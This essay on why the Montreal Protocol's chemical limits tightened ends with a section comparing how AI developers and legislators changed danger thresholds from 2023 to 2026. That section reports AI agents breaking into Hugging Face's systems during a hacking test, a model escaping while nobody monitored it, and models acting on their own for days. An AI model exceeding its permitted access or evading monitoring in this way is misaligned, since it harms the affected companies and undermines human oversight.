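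The total is 28 per cent below the previous budget. allAfrica (2026) reports that the technology panel had by then lowered its estimate slightly, to between $1.23 and $1.69 billion, so the agreed budget covers 41 to 57 per cent of that estimate. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that even EIA, which campaigns for faster cuts, had asked for a budget comparable to the last one, which was below the panel's lowest figure.

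Much of the difference comes from how the panel counted. As instructed, it measured each country's required cuts from its baseline. Suppose a developing country has a baseline of 100 units of HFCs and uses 70. When its limit falls to 90 in 2029, the panel's method counts a cut of 10 units. Donors such as the United States, Japan and the European Union wanted estimates that started from actual consumption, which would show no cut. If the developing country's use grew by 5 per cent a year from 2026, it would not reach the limit until 2032.

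The United States and Australia said that the 2023 budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed. EIA reports that in 2025 American delegates expected the Fund's Executive Committee to approve little more than half of it. About a third of the old budget was carried over, but money can also go unspent because governments are slow to prepare projects or the committee is slow to approve them. The panel's estimate was also generous in assuming that all 19 developing countries then outside the Kigali Amendment would join.

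Small countries had a different complaint. Cuba and several island states said that a country using very little gas still needs officials, customs training and technicians, so its costs do not shrink with its consumption. A method based on tonnes therefore understates its needs.

The settlement postpones part of the dispute. The panel expects developing countries to need $1.1 to 1.3 billion for 2030 to 2032. If the Fund spends its carry-over, donors would then have to contribute about three times as much new money to meet that estimate. The Secretariat, which administers the treaty, is also short of money. It warned in July 2026 that on current trends its cash would fall below the required reserve by 2031, partly because some governments do not pay their share. To save money, the parties agreed to try a shorter mid-year meeting in 2027 and to let the committees on methyl bromide and foams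 report every two years. These savings are sensible when budgets are tight, but the parties will hear less often from some of their experts.

### American rules on HFCs

The United States is the largest donor to the Fund and was one of its strongest critics in these talks. It remains in the Kigali Amendment, and allAfrica does not list it among the 22 governments still outside it in November 2026. Congress also put limits into domestic law in December 2020, when it passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act. The act requires the EPA to cut HFC production and consumption by 85 per cent by 2036. The EPA gives companies yearly allowances, which shrink in the same steps as the treaty's limits.

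The EPA has more freedom over which products may use HFCs. A 2023 rule banned gases with a high warming potential from many kinds of new equipment, with deadlines from 2025 onwards. In October 2025, under President Trump, the agency proposed to loosen it. The change would let installers keep fitting home air conditioners made before 2025 indefinitely. It would also let new supermarket systems use gases with a warming potential of up to 1,400 until 2032, instead of the 2023 rule's limits of 150 or 300.

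The proposal did not change the national allowances. Only Congress can repeal them, and the treaty would still bind the country even if Congress repealed them. But supermarket systems run for many years and need refilling, so each new one that uses a high-warming gas adds to demand in the 2030s, when supply will be much smaller. Looser rules for equipment would probably raise the price of the gas at first and later increase the pressure to relax the allowances.

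### When the ozone layer will recover

The scientific panel's 2022 assessment projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, around 2045 over the Arctic and around 2066 over Antarctica. The panel uses 1980 as its benchmark because the Antarctic hole had barely begun to form by then. The Antarctic dates projected by different models vary by more than two decades, and a volcanic eruption or an unusually cold polar winter can reverse several years of progress for a season.

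The 2066 projection assumes that countries keep to their limits. Most of the delay comes from CFCs released before 1996. Governments can still keep the gas in old foam and refrigerators out of the air by paying to collect and destroy it. They can also reduce feedstock leaks and nitrous oxide emissions, which will matter more as the CFCs decline. Nitrous oxide lasts more than a century in the air, so what farms and factories release in the 2020s will still be destroying ozone after the Antarctic hole is due to close.

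## Why the limits tightened

The parties replaced their first CFC schedule within three years. They took twelve years to bring forward the HCFC phase-out in developing countries, and they have never limited nitrous oxide. The treaty, the advisory panels and the governments were the same in each case. Scholars have offered several explanations for the tightening, and most of them fit CFCs well, but the other chemicals are a harder test of them.

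### What the United States stood to gain

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2007) attributes the treaty's success to American self-interest. He relies on EPA estimates of benefits and costs from the late 1980s, in 1985 dollars, that the economist Scott Barrett had collected.

| | No controls | Only the United States makes the 1987 cuts | All parties make them |
|---|---|---|---|
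| Benefit to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

A country deciding whether to cut pollution usually faces a free-rider problem, because it pays the whole cost of its cut but shares the benefit with everyone. On these estimates, the United States had reason to cut CFCs even alone, since the benefit would have been 65 times the cost. But growth in other countries' use would have undone its effort by 2100, so it also had good reason to want them bound. A treaty raised the estimated return to 170 times the cost.

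Much of that return lay far in the future. The estimate assumed more than five million American skin-cancer deaths by 2165 without controls, against about 200,000 with a 50 per cent cut. It also used a low discount rate, which reduces the value of distant benefits only slightly. Sunstein gives a second estimate, for the whole world up to 2060, based on a Canadian study of 1997. It puts the benefits at about $1.1 trillion and the costs at $235 billion, a return of about five to one, which is still good but not overwhelming like the first. The world's benefits in the second estimate are less than a third of America's in the first, probably mainly because the second stops a century earlier.

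American officials did weigh costs against benefits. In 1987 the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that the skin-cancer deaths avoided were worth far more than the controls would cost, by either industry's or the EPA's cost estimate. Benedick, the chief negotiator, called the study "a major break". *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (Magraw 2008), a reply to Sunstein, disputes his reliance on cost-benefit analysis and his account of what motivates governments.

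Britain does not fit the theory well. Britons get skin cancer too, yet their government opposed deep cuts until the late 1980s. Sunstein attributes this to the influence of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the main British CFC producer and one of the largest in the world, whose exports mattered to the British economy. By 1990 ICI saw a market in substitutes, and the European Community was pressing for a complete phase-out. Scientists had also raised their estimates of the danger by then, and Sunstein's national totals do not separate the effect of those estimates from the effect of ICI's changed interests.

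Someone also has to act on a national interest. Edward Parson, whose 2003 history of the treaty Sunstein cites, thought the most important cause of the 50 per cent cut was a group of activist American officials who took an extreme position and held it for months against opposition at home and abroad. The Reagan administration spent the first half of 1987 arguing about the American interest, so that interest was probably less plain than the estimates suggest.

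### Trade bans and payments

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives more credit to the treaty's design. The parties limited consumption as well as production, which reduced leakage, the movement of production to countries without limits. The ban on trade with non-parties made it costly to stay outside the treaty. Barrett adds that the threat of a ban was credible because carrying it out would protect the parties from leakage.

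He also writes that the parties never had to impose these restrictions. The ban on importing the chemicals from non-parties formally applied from 1990, so he seems to mean that no important country stayed out long enough to be hurt by it. The parties first suspended trade with a member, North Korea, in 2025.

Trade restrictions may also help other environmental treaties grow. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examines 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015, scoring each on 28 kinds of provision that restrict trade. Agreements with higher scores tended to have more amendments and attract more new members. The researchers suggest that restrictions strengthen firms selling cleaner products, which then lobby for stricter rules, while firms in countries outside the treaty press their governments to join.

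This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Governments write trade restrictions into treaties that cover traded goods, such as hazardous waste or ivory, and these goods may be easier to regulate for other reasons. A count of amendments also does not separate tighter rules from looser ones. The researchers acknowledge that Beron and others disputed in 2003 whether the trade rules drew countries into the Montreal Protocol.

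In the model that Wagner (2016) built to study ratification dates, the net benefit of joining rises over time, and each new member can either hasten or delay the next. The dates alone therefore cannot show whether a wave of ratifications happened because governments were reacting to one another or because many of them found joining worthwhile at about the same time.

China and India, which joined only once the Multilateral Fund existed, are more informative cases. Sunstein points out that developing countries saw little reason of their own to cut. One reason may be that skin cancer from ultraviolet light mostly affects people with light skin. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that the benefits of ending these chemicals exceeded the costs by so much that rich countries could in effect pay poorer ones not to build new industries. Donors had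 contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett. That is roughly a ninth of what the EPA had expected the 1987 cuts to cost the United States alone.

*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory paper, argues that developing countries failed to use their strong bargaining position, and that their ten-year grace period made the agreement less stable. The agreement held anyway. By 2010 all 142 developing countries had phased out CFCs and halons, according to the International Science Council (2022), a body that represents scientific organisations. That figure relies on government reports, so the illegal CFC-11 in China a few years later is a reason to treat it with some caution.

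The payments probably did more to bring countries into the treaty than to speed up the phase-outs. Developed countries received nothing from the Fund, yet they ended CFC use first and agreed to the deepest early cuts. But China accepted an earlier HCFC phase-out in 2007 in return for promises of funding, so money has helped tighten the schedule at least once.

### Substitutes and the firms that sold them

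Barrett concedes that the problem was unusually easy. The companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, and the treaty opened a market for the new chemicals as it closed the old one. DuPont is the best-known example of a company that changed its position, and ICI followed. CFCs were also a small part of these companies' business. Jehn observes that an oil company, by contrast, has little left to sell without oil.

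The limits came before the substitutes. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but later gave up because it lacked customers willing to pay more for them. The economist Eugenie Dugoua has since found that the treaty itself spurred research on CFC substitutes, and Sunstein reports that new technology made the phase-out cheaper than the EPA had expected. The limits lowered the cost of substitutes, which made the next limit easier to accept. An estimate based on 1987 costs would therefore have understated how far the parties could tighten the limits.

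The small number of producers probably helped the process begin. A handful of companies could see that they would share the market for replacements, and governments could negotiate with them and count what left their factories.

### Scientists, engineers and the public

Peter Haas, a political scientist, argued in 1992 that experts drove much of the tightening. He described an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who agreed on what caused ozone loss and what to do about it. Members worked inside the EPA and UNEP and influenced both the American position and DuPont's. Benedick's history also gives scientists a central part in the negotiations.

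The best evidence for this view is that DuPont and then the EPA called for a phase-out in 1988, within months of the Ozone Trends Panel's report. But many of the same scientists had warned about CFCs since the 1970s, and European governments were not persuaded then. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran UNEP during the negotiations, thought science had played a small part. A campaigner who visited him in Cairo in 2006 recalls that he held his thumb and forefinger a little way apart to show how much it had mattered. The campaigner took him to mean that science was the foundation but could not solve the problem alone.

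Public alarm drew attention to the scientists' findings. American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half after the first warnings. Jehn, drawing on the sociologist Sheldon Ungar, suggests that people easily grasped the idea of a hole in a protective shield. *Montreal Protocol* (Banerjee, 2025) also puts public awareness first among the treaty's lessons. But giving up spray cans was a small sacrifice, and European governments agreed to the phase-out in 1990 even though most Europeans had been fairly indifferent to the issue in its early years.

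Parson attributes the later tightening to the technology panels, which brought together engineers from the firms that used the chemicals. These engineers knew which processes could change and what had already worked elsewhere, so delegates had a credible answer when an industry claimed that it could not manage.

The panels' answers improved quickly in the early years. Apart from exempted uses, developed countries ended production of the main CFCs, halons and methyl chloroform four to eleven years earlier than most of the experts in 1989 had thought feasible. Those experts could judge only the substitutes they knew about, and a binding deadline gave firms a reason to find more.

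Charles Sabel and David Victor build a broader theory on this in their book *Fixing the Climate*. As the International Science Council summarises it, the negotiators began with a "thin" consensus and wrote provisions with little detail. Chemical companies and local regulators then experimented to find out what worked, and regular reviews spread the results. On this account, diplomacy mostly follows and supports practical work. The end dates for CFCs and halons agreed at Copenhagen fit this account, because they matched the ones DuPont had already set for itself. The account also weakens the claim that the limits drove the change, because limits that follow industry's progress partly reflect changes that would have happened anyway.

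The panels have not always found that tighter limits were feasible. The methyl bromide committee left most of the American requests for exemptions intact, and in 2018 the parties cited the technology panel's findings when they loosened the HCFC rules. The technology panel now expects aviation to depend on halon 1301 for decades. An honest expert body will support a tighter limit when substitutes exist and an exemption when they do not, so its effect on the limits depends on the available technology.

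### Five chemicals under the same rules

Lawyers often credit the treaty's procedure for the tighter limits, especially the adjustments that bind every party without ratification. Barrett notes that by 1998 the parties had adjusted or amended the treaty seven times. Laurens and others found in 2023 that environmental treaties with a governing body and amendment procedures change more often, though *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* treats such features as enabling change more than causing it. The Montreal Protocol's procedure for adjusting a limit has barely changed since 1990, so it cannot explain why the parties treated one chemical differently from another.

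| Chemical | Proof of harm | Ready substitutes | Who makes or releases it | Payment to developing countries | Speed of tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Strong theory in 1987, measured losses by 1988 | For most uses within a few years | A few large firms that could also sell the replacements | Yes, from 1991 | From a half cut to a full phase-out in under three years |
| Methyl bromide | Accepted, though oceans and plants also emit it | Partial, and different for each crop and soil | Few makers, many growers | Yes | From a freeze to an end date in three years, then exemptions until 2025 |
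| HCFCs | Accepted, but much weaker per tonne than CFCs | For many uses, often HFCs | Chemical firms, increasingly in China and India | Yes, with more promised in 2007 | Earlier dates for developing countries after twelve years |
| HFCs | Strong for warming, none for ozone | For some uses, while others face heat or fire risks | Chemical firms in rich and developing countries | Yes, from a shrinking budget | None in ten years |
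| Nitrous oxide | Strong | Few for fertiliser | Farms everywhere, and some chemical plants | No | No limit |

The parties limited CFCs before anyone had shown that chlorine caused the Antarctic ozone hole, but they have not even agreed to study a limit on nitrous oxide, which has been the most important ozone-depleting emission since at least 2009. Proof of harm therefore does not explain which chemicals they limited. Jehn attributes the neglect of nitrous oxide to the strength of the farm lobby. That may be right, but the treaty works by counting factory output and imports, which would also make emissions from fertilised fields hard to limit.

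Only a few companies made methyl bromide, as with CFCs, but this was not enough to prevent resistance to its phase-out. The resistance came from growers, who were spread across farm states and had no new product to gain from. Jehn, summarising work by the sociologist Brian Gareau, reports that research before the phase-out had suggested it would cause no real market disruption. On this view, the growers' fears were largely mistaken, but those fears still led them to lobby.

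The United States and Europe also swapped sides. American negotiators pushed for deep CFC cuts, which European governments resisted, and then sought large exemptions for methyl bromide, to which European governments objected. The costs to each side's industries explain this better than a general American commitment to the ozone layer or a general European caution. American firms expected to profit from CFC substitutes, while American strawberry and tomato growers expected only losses from limits on methyl bromide.

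The availability of substitutes best explains the pattern in the table, though imperfectly. Limits tightened fastest where replacements were improving quickly and the producers could sell them. HFCs are the main exception. Their limits have not been tightened, although many substitutes are already on sale and most developing countries use less than their limits allow. Money, the flammability of some substitutes and the overlap with the HCFC phase-out are all reasons not to bring the dates forward. It may also be too soon to judge, since the parties took twelve years to tighten the HCFC limits and only ten have passed since the Kigali Amendment set limits on HFCs.

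The effect of payment is harder to assess. The Fund covers every chemical that has a limit, so developing countries have never had a limit without funding, and the record does not show whether one could have worked.

### Whether the first target was simply weak

Some of the early tightening may only reflect how little the parties asked for in 1987. Sunstein describes the 50 per cent cut as a compromise between the American opening proposal and the European offer of a freeze. The EPA knew the cut was too small to stop chlorine from building up. It covered the cheapest reductions, and tightening the limits further was easy while other cheap ones remained.

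The baseline may also have been generous. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, tested whether countries had raised their output before the talks to gain a better starting point. They modelled the United States and the rest of the world as two players, each guessing what the other would do, and found that such behaviour raised total world production, though the two sides behaved differently. A 50 per cent cut from an inflated level allows more production than the same cut from a normal one. However, the model is simple, and growth in new uses was also raising CFC output in 1985 and 1986.

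In a 1997 study that Sunstein relies on, the economists Murdoch and Sandler found that many countries had cut their CFC emissions before the treaty took effect, and by more than it required. They concluded that governments were largely acting in their own interest. If so, the first schedule required few of them to change, and a tighter one was only a small burden. Sunstein cautions that governments may have cut early because they expected the treaty, in which case it changed their behaviour before it was in force.

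Counting revisions can therefore be misleading. A treaty that required a full phase-out by 1996 from the start would have had nothing to tighten and would have protected the ozone layer better. Tolba would have replied that nobody would have signed it. He called the Protocol a "start and strengthen" treaty. The parties accepted modest cuts, learned from carrying them out, and became confident enough to go further.

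The history supports him on the first point. The European Community would not have signed a 95 per cent cut in 1987, and it asked for a full phase-out three years later. But a modest start does not guarantee that limits will be tightened. Methyl bromide began with a freeze, the weakest possible limit, and its phase-out date came with two decades of exemptions. The HFC limits began loose for most developing countries and have not changed. The early CFC schedule left the parties room to tighten it, and they did so because evidence and substitutes both arrived between 1988 and 1992.

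A modest start also has a drawback. Because CFCs last so long, each year of delay before 1990 added chlorine that will take several years to clear. Tolba's method suits problems in which an early, partial cut gains time, so it would be a poor choice for one in which the damage arrives all at once.

### Whaling and Kyoto

The whaling convention of 1946 has a similar procedure but a different result. Its members can change catch limits by a three-quarters vote, without ratification. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* counts 70 amendments to the rules. But a government is not bound by a change if it objects within 90 days. In 1982 the members voted 25 to 7 to suspend commercial whaling. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, and they were among the countries with the most at stake. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure over fishing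 rights and left the convention in 2019. Norway kept its objection and still hunts whales commercially.

The comparison suggests that binding every party matters most when a few countries would bear most of the cost. But the ban on opting out may not explain the different outcomes. The ozone parties have never outvoted anyone, and the whaling countries had no substitute that would have let their fleets earn the same money. Without the right to object, some whaling countries might have left sooner. Norway's government would have had to choose between complying and leaving, as some thought the United States might have to over methyl bromide. The ozone parties avoided that by granting exemptions.

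The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was meant to work like the ozone treaty, with a small first cut followed by larger ones. Developed countries were to reduce their emissions by about 5 per cent on average between 2008 and 2012. Barrett identifies several design faults. The limits lasted only five years, although a coal plant built at the time would run for forty or fifty. Developing countries had no limits, and the treaty had no trade measures to keep members in. The United States never ratified it.

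The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing a target was weak as well. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but its limit for that period could not be set without its consent, so it could ask for a looser limit to cancel the penalty. Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30 per cent above its target, and it later withdrew. In 2012 the remaining parties agreed on deeper cuts for 2013 to 2020, without Canada, Japan or Russia. The new limits needed ratification and took effect on 31 December 2020, the day they expired, whereas the Montreal Protocol's 2007 HCFC adjustment became binding within eight months.

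Kyoto's parties might have done little better with the ozone treaty's rules. Sunstein shows that influential American studies found Kyoto would cost the United States more than the country would gain, and fossil fuel producers had no replacement they were eager to sell. Barrett still thinks design mattered and recommends separate agreements for individual gases and sectors, each with its own means of enforcement. But he is unsure whether severe trade penalties would help a treaty like Kyoto. Countries outside the treaty might not believe the threat or accept it as legitimate, and members might respond by weakening the limits.

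### Which conditions look necessary

The history of a single treaty can rule out some of these explanations more easily than it can confirm any. Nitrous oxide shows that proof of harm is not enough, and HFCs show that a fast legal procedure is not enough either, at least within ten years. The 1987 CFC limits show that governments can act before the proof is complete. There is no similar evidence that any particular condition was necessary, because CFCs had nearly every favourable condition at once.

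Two conditions seem most likely to have been necessary for tightening the limits. The first is a substitute that users can adopt at a bearable cost, or a realistic prospect of one. Where this was missing, the parties granted exemptions or set no limit, even after they had agreed on the harm. The second is a small number of places where the limit can be applied, such as factories or ports. Every chemical the parties have controlled passes through such places, but most nitrous oxide does not. Deliberate choices helped create both conditions. Firms developed substitutes because they expected limits, and the parties chose to count production instead of emissions.

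A large country that expected to gain from going first seems to have been almost essential to starting the treaty. In 1987 that was the United States. Other countries have sometimes led since then, and small states such as Micronesia proposed the HFC limits, but these passed only after the United States and China had backed them.

The binding procedure, the expert panels and the trade rules each plausibly made tightening faster or wider, but the rich countries might well have ended CFC use by the late 1990s even if one of them had been missing. The Fund's payments were more important. The rich countries could have acted without the Fund, but China and India had declined to join the treaty without it, and a phase-out that left them free to build CFC industries would eventually have failed.

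These rankings rest on weak evidence. The five chemicals are not independent cases, because the same officials and companies carried their experience from one to the next, and success with CFCs made the later agreements easier to imagine. Participants, including Benedick, wrote some of the most influential accounts and had reason to stress their own roles. The study of 647 treaties avoids that problem, but it measures only how often treaties grow, and a treaty can grow for decades without protecting anything.

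## How AI danger thresholds have been changed, 2023 to 2026

The ozone limits are set in one treaty, and its parties can change them only together. AI has no equivalent arrangement, and developers and legislators set danger thresholds separately. Developers write capability levels into their own safety policies. Each level describes something a model might be able to do, such as helping a person with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and the developer plans further safeguards for models that can do it. Legislators base their thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and impose duties on developers who exceed them.

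A capability level describes the danger directly, but it is difficult to test for and the results can be disputed. The number of computing operations used to train a model is easy to count, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

### The first company policies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first policy in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company can rewrite its own thresholds. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and list what changed. No one outside the company has to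 agree, and there is no notice period. Anthropic had issued nine versions by July 2026, five of them since February.

Anthropic has also changed the evidence it requires. Its 2023 policy called for tests after every three months of improvements to a trained model, with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing. In October 2024 the company doubled the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. It had found in its own review, published in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), that one round of tests was three days late and that others lacked the sixfold margin. Anthropic said that rushing tests made them worse and that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence.

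Anthropic now had to make the case that a model was far enough below a threshold, rather than run prescribed tests. This was stricter in principle because doubt counted against the model, but Anthropic's own staff made the case and its own executives judged it.

Anthropic added a threshold in 2024 for models that can greatly speed up AI research, and another in 2025 for models that would substantially help moderately resourced states develop weapons. It also downgraded the threshold for models that can copy themselves and keep running without human help. Under the 2023 policy, reaching that threshold would have triggered stricter safeguards. From October 2024 it would trigger only more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level it first described, was not dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards.

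In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, it also narrowed the security requirement so that the company no longer had to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that amateurs seeking a weapon were more likely to trick a public model into helping than to obtain a stolen one. The argument is reasonable, but the company lowered the requirement just before it had to meet it.

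### Persuasion, and what rivals do

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked four kinds of danger, including persuasion. Its highest persuasion level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the company still has a part in the problem even if society has to deal with much of it. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, so the companies do not agree on which dangers need one.

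The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the danger for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. It promised to announce any adjustment publicly and to remain more protective than the rival.

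These conditions limit the clause, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If one unguarded model already gave a would-be attacker most of the help he needed, a second company could loosen its safeguards a little and argue, perhaps correctly, that it had added almost nothing to the risk. Several companies could do the same in turn, and the small additions would add up. The promise to keep safeguards stronger than the weakest rival's would not prevent this if that rival kept weakening its own.

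Google DeepMind included a milder version of the same idea in its February 2025 framework, writing that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

A company also interprets its own rules. In February 2026 safety experts said that OpenAI had failed to put required safeguards in place for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for hacking. The safeguards were meant to address misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that they applied only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported the dispute again in July, after other OpenAI models had reportedly acted on their own for days.

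### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made the firmest promise of the three. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The original wording was a little softer. In a line quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safeguards fall behind.

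On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge in an update that Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the most significant to the policy so far. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons that day, including that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and by then stronger models had already come out. Anthropic added that a company uncertain about the risk cannot easily persuade others to act.

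Anthropic also wrote that governments had moved slowly and that it could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model against the most capable states was "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons.

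The company replaced the pledge with commitments that depend on its rivals. The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. The promise to copy a better safeguard is not limited to those models.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
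| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards match theirs |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither promise to delay covers a close race against a competitor whose safety is poor or unknown. A pause in that situation would hurt the company most and perhaps be most valuable to everyone else. If two equal rivals both adopted this policy and neither could verify the other's safeguards, neither would have to stop. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but has not promised to.

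Anthropic's defenders can say that a promise the company expected to break was worth little, and that admitting this was better than redefining the thresholds until they were easy to meet. Critics reply that people had relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now disregard such promises from any lab. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding. The catastrophic risks the pledge was meant to prevent had not become smaller, and the company's reasons for the change are mostly about what it could achieve alone.

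### Precautions and pauses

Companies have also acted before they had proof of danger. Anthropic applied its Level 3 safeguards in 2025 without having established that its models needed them. It treated the uncertainty as a reason to add protection, and it judged the burden reasonable.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Separately, early tests suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest level for hacking, Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events as reasons for slowing down.

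By 18 August OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and delayed much of its research on Astra and on hacking until security was tougher. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given. The company had therefore slowed its work before it was sure the model had crossed the threshold.

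According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the incident also led OpenAI to begin rewriting its framework and to require real-time monitoring of its most capable training runs. The company had admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing those runs need.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes further changes. Frontier models now train without access to the live internet. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board oversees them.

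OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models again in September, to work on safety and security. It also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, described the September pause as a real competitive cost.

OpenAI can still release a model that it rates Critical. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which has that rating, to a small group of vetted customers who look for security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The threshold determines which safeguards and customers are acceptable.

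Anthropic also slowed down, nine months after dropping its pledge. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to think that safety work needed time to catch up, and he argued this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In November he announced that the first stage of training for Anthropic's next frontier model would start in January, at least six weeks late, and that more than 100 additional employees would move to safety projects. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

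Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another. But the company had announced new versions of two Claude models on 9 November, so the slowdown did not stop its product launches.

No threshold required Anthropic's delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei calls the company's measures experiments and does not present them as permanent commitments. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop for weeks and survive. They are weaker evidence about what developers will do in future, because the executives who chose to pause can choose not to next time.

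Both companies asked for common rules on 30 November. OpenAI proposed a series of thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. To pass the first, they would have to show that they can reliably monitor a model. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier.

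OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model gives each correct next piece a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and a better model scores lower. Perplexity is easier to measure than the ability to make a weapon, but it is a weaker guide to particular dangers.

Amodei wants a government agency to set capability thresholds, which he prefers to caps on computing. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for legislation, including an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much more capable model to build its successors, but it gives no values for the thresholds.

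### Training compute in law

The European Union, California and New York had all written compute thresholds into law by the end of 2025. Developers may exceed these thresholds but must then do more, such as assess the risks, publish a safety plan or report serious incidents. Anthropic says that voluntary policies like its own helped shape these laws.

| Law | Figure | Who may change it | Changes by December 2026 |
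|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | None apparent |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The legislature, on yearly advice from the state's technology department | None apparent |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | The legislature | Figure kept, but the test for which companies are covered changed |

The American figure is ten times the European one. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ operations in about twelve days and 10²⁶ in nearly four months.

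The EU has the fastest procedure for changing its threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and the Commission must amend that threshold when technology requires it. It does this through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Opponents therefore have to gather enough votes to block a change, as they did with the 50 per cent cut in the 1987 ozone treaty.

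The law lets the Commission raise or lower the figure. It also lets a developer argue that its model is not dangerous despite exceeding the figure, and lets the Commission apply the same duties to a model below it.

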